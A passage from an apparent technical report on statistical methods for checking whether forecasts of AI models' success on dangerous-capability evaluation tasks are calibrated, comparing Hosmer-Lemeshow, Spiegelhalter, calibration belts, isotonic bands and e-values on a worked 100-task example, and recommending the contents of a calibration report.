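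Even the lenient standard of one expected success and one expected failure per group allows at most six groups from a dozen results, and only if every prediction is near 0.5. If every prediction is 0.2, each group needs five results, so a dozen can fill only two groups. At that prediction, the usual rule of five would require 25 results for a single group.

Putting all 12 results in one group doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the forecaster gives each of 12 models a 0.2 probability of crossing the threshold. An exact one-sided test at the 5% level rejects the predictions only if at least six models cross it. If the true probability is 0.4, twice the prediction, the test rejects them only a third of the time. The outcomes are also unlikely to be independent, because once one of a company's models crosses a threshold, its successors usually will too.

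### The most favourable case

The test works best when there are many unrelated tasks, none of them was used to make the predictions, each is attempted once, and the predictions lie between about 0.2 and 0.8. The evaluator should also fix the budget, tools and model version before the forecast. CyberGym's 1,507 tasks would be enough for one agent if few of them are closely related.

With 1,000 such tasks, each of ten groups has 100 outcomes, with at least about 20 expected successes and 20 expected failures. The chi-square approximation is good, and the test rejects calibrated predictions about 5% of the time. If the predictions are near 0.5 and are all too low by 5 percentage points, the test detects the error about 54% of the time, while a test of the total number of successes detects it 89% of the time.

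The ten groups are more useful when errors cancel in the total. Suppose the forecaster is overconfident, so that predictions below 0.5 are 10 percentage points too low and an equal number above 0.5 are 10 percentage points too high. The ten-group test detects these errors more than 99% of the time.

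## Methods that depend less on grouping

An overconfident forecaster's predictions are too low below 0.5 and too high above it. An evaluator can detect this without grouping the predictions, by fitting a curve to them or by weighting their errors. These methods avoid arbitrary cutpoints, but each misses some errors, and most assume independent outcomes.

### The calibration intercept and slope

The simplest curve is a straight line on the log-odds scale. If p is the forecaster's prediction and π the corrected probability, the analyst fits

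ln(π / (1 − π)) = a + b ln(p / (1 − p))

to the outcomes. As before, calibrated predictions have an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1, and overconfident ones have a slope below 1. If the slope is 1, a positive intercept means that the predictions are too low everywhere.

In the worked example with 100 tasks, the intercept is 0.31 and the slope is 0.72. Applying this correction changes a prediction of 0.05 to 0.14 but a prediction of 0.95 only to 0.92, so it mostly affects tasks that looked hard. To test the intercept and slope together, the analyst doubles the gain in log-likelihood from the correction and compares it with a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. The test statistic is 4.42, with a p-value of 0.11. The ten-group test gave a p-value of 0.29 on the same data, partly because it uses ten degrees of freedom.

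Ebrahim and El-Kotory point out that this test cannot detect errors that a straight line cannot fit. If the true probabilities lie above the predictions at both ends of the scale and below them in the middle, the best-fitting line can still have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The test also needs new outcomes, because on the data used to fit a logistic model the intercept is always 0 and the slope is always 1.

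### Spiegelhalter's z

The Brier score averages the squared errors (y − p)². If a prediction is right, its squared error has an expected value of p(1 − p). Because y is always 0 or 1, the difference simplifies to

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (y − p)(1 − 2p).

Spiegelhalter's test adds up these differences and divides the sum by its standard deviation:

z = Σ(y − p)(1 − 2p) / √[Σ(1 − 2p)² p(1 − p)].

For calibrated predictions, z roughly follows the standard normal curve. The weight 1 − 2p is positive below 0.5 and negative above it, so when predictions are overconfident, the errors on both sides of 0.5 push z in the same direction. But if every prediction is too low by the same amount and the predictions are spread evenly over the scale, the errors cancel. Suppose a forecaster gives 50 tasks a probability of 0.4 and another 50 a probability of 0.6, when the true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.7. Then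 z averages zero, and the test rejects the predictions only about 5% of the time.

The test of the total number of successes has the opposite strengths. In the 100-task example, the model succeeded on 56 tasks, compared with an expected 50. The standard deviation is 4.09, so z is 1.47. Spiegelhalter's z is 3.10/1.85, or 1.68. Neither reaches the two-sided 5% cutoff of 1.96.

### The GiViTI calibration belt

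GiViTI is an Italian research group on intensive care. In its calibration belt, Finazzi, Poole and colleagues (2011), in *Calibration Belt for Quality-of-Care Assessment Based on Dichotomous Outcomes*, replaced the straight line with a polynomial:

ln(π / (1 − π)) = a₀ + a₁g + a₂g² + …, where g = ln(p / (1 − p)).

On new data, the procedure starts with the straight line and adds one power of g at a time until the next term does not significantly improve the fit. The belt is a confidence band around the resulting curve. Where the belt excludes the diagonal, on which observed and predicted probabilities are equal, it shows whether the predictions are too high or too low.

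Finazzi and colleagues applied the method to 194 patients in one intensive-care unit. The predicted and observed death rates were almost the same, at 33% and 32%. However, the belt lay below the diagonal for predictions above 0.83, so the sickest patients survived more often than predicted. The test of the fitted curve gave a p-value of 0.048.

The Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic for the same patients was 32.4 with ten degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.0003). Across the groups, mortality was above the predictions, then below, then above, then below again. A straight line smooths out such swings. This helps if they are noise, as they may be with about 19 patients per group, but it would hide a real error of that shape.

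In the 100-task example, a squared term does not improve the fit enough to enter the curve, so the belt's test is nearly the same as the test of the intercept and slope.

### Isotonic curves

An isotonic curve assumes only that the true success rate never falls as the prediction rises. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds the best such curve by merging neighbouring predictions wherever the observed rate falls. From the lowest predictions to the highest, the success rates in the 100-task example are

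0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 1.0.

The fall from 0.5 to 0.3 makes the algorithm merge those two sets of tasks, which gives both a rate of 0.4. The next rate is also 0.4, so no further merging is needed there. The algorithm then merges 0.7 and 0.6 into 0.65. The final curve is

0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.65, 0.65, 0.8, 0.8, 1.0.

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) replaces the usual plot of observed rates in fixed groups with this curve. For 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, the paper found that plots with 9, 10 and 11 groups looked drastically different. The isotonic method doesn't require analysts to choose the number of groups, so they all get the same curve from the same data. However, the outcomes determine which forecasts the algorithm merges, so an analyst cannot put the merged groups into the Hosmer-Lemeshow formula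 and use the ordinary chi-square distribution.

The curve needs a band because even calibrated predictions rarely produce an exact diagonal. A consistency band, drawn around the diagonal, shows how far the curve would stray by chance if the predictions were calibrated. A confidence band surrounds the estimated curve instead and shows which true success rates are compatible with the data. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), a later paper with almost the same title, uses consistency bands by default because they show whether chance alone could explain the curve's departures from the diagonal. The confidence band is more useful for a safety decision because it shows how far the predictions could still underestimate the true success rates.

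### Confidence bands with a guarantee

*Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) presents a confidence band that covers the whole calibration curve at once and is valid for any sample size. The method calculates exact binomial limits for the success rate in every run of neighbouring predictions. Because the curve never falls, the upper limit for a run also applies to all lower predictions, and the lower limit to all higher ones. At each prediction, the band uses the tightest of these limits.

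With ten distinct predictions there are 55 runs and 110 limits, so each limit may be wrong with probability of only 0.05/110. This makes the band very wide in small samples. For the tasks predicted at 0.25 in the 100-task example, it runs from about 0.10 to 0.71. Dimitriadis and colleagues say a usefully narrow band requires at least 5,000 observations.

They also tested models of low birth weight on a million US births. For one model, the Hosmer-Lemeshow p-value was essentially zero, yet the band contained the diagonal everywhere. At a prediction of 5%, the band for the true rate ran from 4.6% to 6.7%. If the true rate was 6.7%, the model underestimated the risk by a quarter. A decision maker can compare the band with a tolerance, but can't do this with the p-value. If the whole band lies within the tolerance, the predictions pass an equivalence test.

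In simulations with rising curves, the guaranteed band was wider than necessary: its nominal coverage was 95%, but it contained the true curve more than 99.8% of the time. The GiViTI belt rarely achieved its stated coverage unless the true curve had the shape that the belt assumes. With a few hundred tasks, an evaluator therefore has to choose between a belt that may be too narrow and a guaranteed band that is probably too wide to be conclusive.

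The assumption that the curve rises can also fail. A forecaster who relies on human task time may give high probabilities to short tasks that are unusually hard for a model, which then succeeds on them less often than on tasks with lower predictions. Dimitriadis and colleagues have a test for such violations, but it needs a lot of data. In their simulations, it detected the most pronounced violation 1% of the time with 512 outcomes and 81% of the time with 2,048.

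### Cumulative errors

Another approach sorts the tasks by prediction and keeps a running total of the errors y − p. If the predictions are calibrated, the total varies randomly around zero. *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (2023) bases a test on this total that needs no grouping or smoothing setting. The test combines the final total with the largest gap between the running total and a straight line from zero to the final total. For calibrated predictions, these two quantities are independent in large samples.

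In the 100-task example, the running total climbs to 5.5 over the first 30 tasks and ends at 6, so nearly all the excess successes come from the tasks with the lowest predictions. The final total gives a p-value of 0.14, and the largest departure gives about 0.24. Combining these two independent p-values with Fisher's method gives 0.15. The running total suggests that the lowest predictions are too low, but the test is not strong enough to establish this.

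### E-values

Henzi and colleagues replace the p-value with a bet against the forecaster. Before each outcome, a sceptic names a rival probability q. The *e-value* of that outcome is the likelihood ratio

q/p after a success, or (1 − q)/(1 − p) after a failure.

If p is right, the expected e-value is p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1, so the bet is fair. The product of the e-values over many outcomes is the factor by which the sceptic's money grows. Fair bets multiply the sceptic's money by 20 or more at most 5% of the time, so the test rejects the forecasts when the product reaches 20.

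This suits threshold predictions, which arrive one model at a time. In the earlier example, three of five new models with forecasts of 0.2 reached the Critical level. If a sceptic had named 0.4 for each, the product would be 2³ × 0.75² = 4.5. If the next three models also reach the level, the product doubles to 9, 18 and then 36. The evaluator can check after every model and decide whether to stop without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%. With an ordinary p-value, the rate can exceed 5% if the evaluator keeps adding data until the result looks significant.

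The outcomes can be dependent, but each forecast must be right given all earlier outcomes. Repeated attempts at one task break this condition. Suppose a forecaster gives each of eight attempts a probability of 0.5, and the model solves half of such tasks on every attempt and the rest on none. A sceptic who sees the first attempt succeed can bet on a probability of 0.9 for each of the other seven and multiply the stake by 1.8⁷, or about 61, so the test rejects a forecast that was right on average.

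When all the outcomes are already available, Henzi and colleagues use half the data to estimate q with an isotonic curve and bet on the other half, then average over many random splits. In their simulations, this version rejected calibrated predictions at most 1% of the time, but it had less power than the Hosmer-Lemeshow test. A version that used the true probabilities had about as much power as the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, so most of the loss comes from estimating q. The version that estimates q needed more than about 2,000 outcomes to detect a slight curve reliably. Ebrahim found that with 1,000 cases and a slight curve, most e-values were below 1, so the sceptic usually lost money.

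The e-value also depends somewhat on how the data are randomly split. For the corrected credit-card predictions, which passed or failed the Hosmer-Lemeshow test depending on the grouping, the e-value was 20.04. Other random splits gave values from about 16 to 27, on both sides of the cutoff. But an evaluator who treats the e-value as an amount of evidence, rather than as a pass or a failure, would reach much the same conclusion from 16 as from 27.

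### The July 2026 comparison

In July 2026, Ebrahim and El-Kotory published the broadest comparison of these methods. They ran more than twenty tests on simulated datasets of 200 to 5,000 cases, repeating each setting 10,000 times. They simulated correct models with five input distributions, some of which produced many extreme predictions, and wrong models that left out either a squared term or an interaction.

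The Hosmer-Lemeshow test kept its Type I error rate close to 5% but had less power than five others:

- McCullagh's test and the Osius-Rojek test keep the ungrouped Pearson statistic but compare it with a better estimate of its mean and variance.
- The le Cessie-van Houwelingen test averages the errors of cases with similar inputs, so that errors in the same direction stand out.
- The Stute-Zhu test uses a running total of errors and finds its p-value by simulating new outcomes from the fitted model.
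- The GiViTI test uses the polynomial behind the calibration belt.

These five tests had Type I error rates close to 5% with 500 or more cases. With 200 cases, the Osius-Rojek test rejected 7% to 10% of correct models in the settings with the most extreme predictions.

McCullagh's test detected the stronger interaction more than 70% of the time with only 200 cases, whereas no test in the simulations by Hosmer and colleagues detected their strongest interaction more than 11.2% of the time. But the model fitted by Hosmer and colleagues left out the whole characteristic, while Ebrahim and El-Kotory left out only its interaction with x. Better tests can therefore detect some interactions, but they do not solve the problem of errors that cancel among cases with the same prediction.

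The comparison tested every model on the data used to fit it, so the ranking may not hold when an evaluator checks forecasts on new outcomes. Testing on the fitting data also explains why Spiegelhalter's test rejected almost no models, right or wrong. On the fitting data, but not on new outcomes, Σ(y − p) and Σ(y − p)g must equal zero, where g is the log-odds of the prediction. Spiegelhalter's test weights each y − p by 1 − 2p, which is close to a straight-line function of g over most of the scale, so its sum is also close to zero.

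The results were less encouraging on real data, where eight tests, including all five recommended ones, did not reject the low-birth-weight model without its two interactions. The p-values for the recommended tests were 0.12 for Stute-Zhu, 0.36 for Osius-Rojek, 0.59 for GiViTI, 0.72 for le Cessie-van Houwelingen and 0.94 for McCullagh.

Ebrahim and El-Kotory say that a smoothed calibration curve revealed the problem, because it moved above and below the diagonal and came closer to it once they added the interactions. This is weak evidence. They don't describe a confidence band around the curve, and with 188 births, such deviations can easily be noise. Adding terms fitted to the same data also tends to bring a curve closer to the diagonal, even if the terms are spurious.

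### A check on one region

All the general tests pass the forecaster in the 100-task example. The p-values below are two-sided where the test has a direction.

| Test | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Hosmer-Lemeshow, ten groups | C = 11.92 | 0.29 |
| Total number of successes | z = 1.47 | 0.14 |
| Intercept and slope | 4.42 | 0.11 |
| Spiegelhalter | z = 1.68 | 0.09 |
| The 30 lowest predictions together | z = 2.89 | 0.004 |

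The last test uses only the 30 tasks with the lowest predictions, which had 10 successes instead of the expected 4.5. The variance of that count is 3.625, so z = 5.5/1.90 = 2.89. The bell curve is a rough approximation when so few successes are expected. An exact calculation gives a 0.8% chance of 10 or more successes if the predictions are right.

This result counts only if the evaluator named those 30 tasks before seeing any outcomes. Otherwise, the evaluator could have picked whichever region looked worst. Ten sets of tasks contain 55 runs of one or more adjacent sets, and multiplying the p-value of 0.008 by 55 gives 0.44. That correction is too severe because the runs overlap. But even if the evaluator would have considered only runs that start at the lowest prediction, there were ten of them, and multiplying by 10 gives 0.08.

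The planned decision can determine the region instead. An evaluator who installs safeguards when a prediction exceeds 0.2, the cutoff from the cost rule of Silva Filho and colleagues, could commit in advance to a one-sided test of the tasks with predictions below that cutoff. In the example, those 20 tasks had 5 successes instead of the expected 2. The exact p-value is 0.041, so the evaluator would reject the predictions even though they pass every general test.

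Such a check cannot detect errors elsewhere on the scale. If the forecaster's predictions of 0.5 had been far too low, the check would have missed it, so it has to accompany a curve for the whole scale.

### Task families and new models

None of these methods solves the problem of dependent outcomes. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan warn that their bands assume independent or at least exchangeable cases, and Ebrahim and El-Kotory leave clustered data for future work.

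One remedy is to resample whole task families, as METR does for its time horizons. To apply this to a calibration curve or a total, the analyst draws families at random with replacement, recalculates the curve or total each time, and uses the spread of the results as the uncertainty.

A simple formula gives a similar answer for a total. Let G be the number of successes in a family minus the expected number. Then

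z = ΣG / √(ΣG²),

where the sums run over families. Suppose the 30 lowest predictions come from six families of five tasks, each with 0.75 expected successes, and the families have 5, 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0 successes. The gaps still add up to 5.5, but the square root of the sum of their squares is 4.94, so z falls from 2.89 to 1.11. Most of the excess comes from one family that the model solved completely, which may be a single surprise rather than five.

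Another remedy is a model with random effects, which lets each cluster have its own calibration curve and estimates how much the curves vary. In *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling*, Barreñada, Campo and colleagues (2025) developed three ways to do this, because no method was commonly accepted, and applied them to 2,489 patients with ovarian tumours in 14 clusters of hospital data. The methods give a confidence interval for the average curve and a wider prediction interval for the curve in a hospital outside the study.

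The prediction interval could be especially useful for AI evaluations if each AI model is treated like a hospital, because it would estimate how well the forecasts might be calibrated for the next model. The average curve cannot show this. But different AI models usually attempt the same tasks, so their outcomes are linked in a way that hospital patients' outcomes are not. The method also treats the next model as a random draw from the same population, although new models are usually stronger than old ones.

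One of the three methods fits a separate curve to each cluster and then combines the curves. This is feasible with a median of 189 patients per cluster, but not with METR's task families, which contain 1 to 20 tasks each. When clusters are small, Barreñada and colleagues recommend estimating cluster-specific curves with a single mixed model, since it also uses data from the other clusters to estimate each curve.

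Neither remedy is reliable with so few families. Resampling six families can never produce one unlike those six, and six are too few to estimate how much families vary. An evaluator can instead report the result under several assumed correlations between tasks in the same family. If the correlation is 0.2, the variance in the example rises by a factor of 1.8 and z is 2.15. If it is 0.5, z is 1.67. The conclusion then depends on an assumption that the evaluator cannot check without data from more families.

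### What a calibration report should contain

A calibration report for a dangerous-capability evaluation should use outcomes that played no part in producing the forecasts. If the forecaster has already seen other tasks from the same families, the forecasts will look more accurate than they would be on unfamiliar tasks. The report should therefore hold out whole families and, where possible, whole AI models. It should also state the numbers of tasks, families and attempts, the token budget, the tools and the model version.

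The main result should be a calibration curve with a band that accounts for task families, for example by resampling them. The report should state the type of band, because readers can easily mistake a consistency band for limits on the true success rate. It should also show how many predictions fall in each part of the probability scale and publish each prediction with its outcomes, so that others can apply different methods.

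The report should state the tolerance that the decision-makers chose before the outcomes were known, and compare the band with it. The 30 lowest predictions in the 100-task example averaged 0.15, and the observed successes are compatible with a true rate of about 19% to 50% if the tasks are independent. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the error could be acceptable or too large, so the report should call the result inconclusive instead of a pass.

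Finally, the plan should include at least one check of the region where an underestimate would do the most harm, such as the tasks an evaluator plans to skip. It should specify the region, the direction of the error and the test in advance, and divide the 5% error rate among the checks if there are several. The region should also contain enough tasks. A one-sided test needs about 90 independent tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true success rate of 25% where the forecaster predicted 15%, or about 160 if the tasks come in families of five with a correlation of 0.2 within each family.
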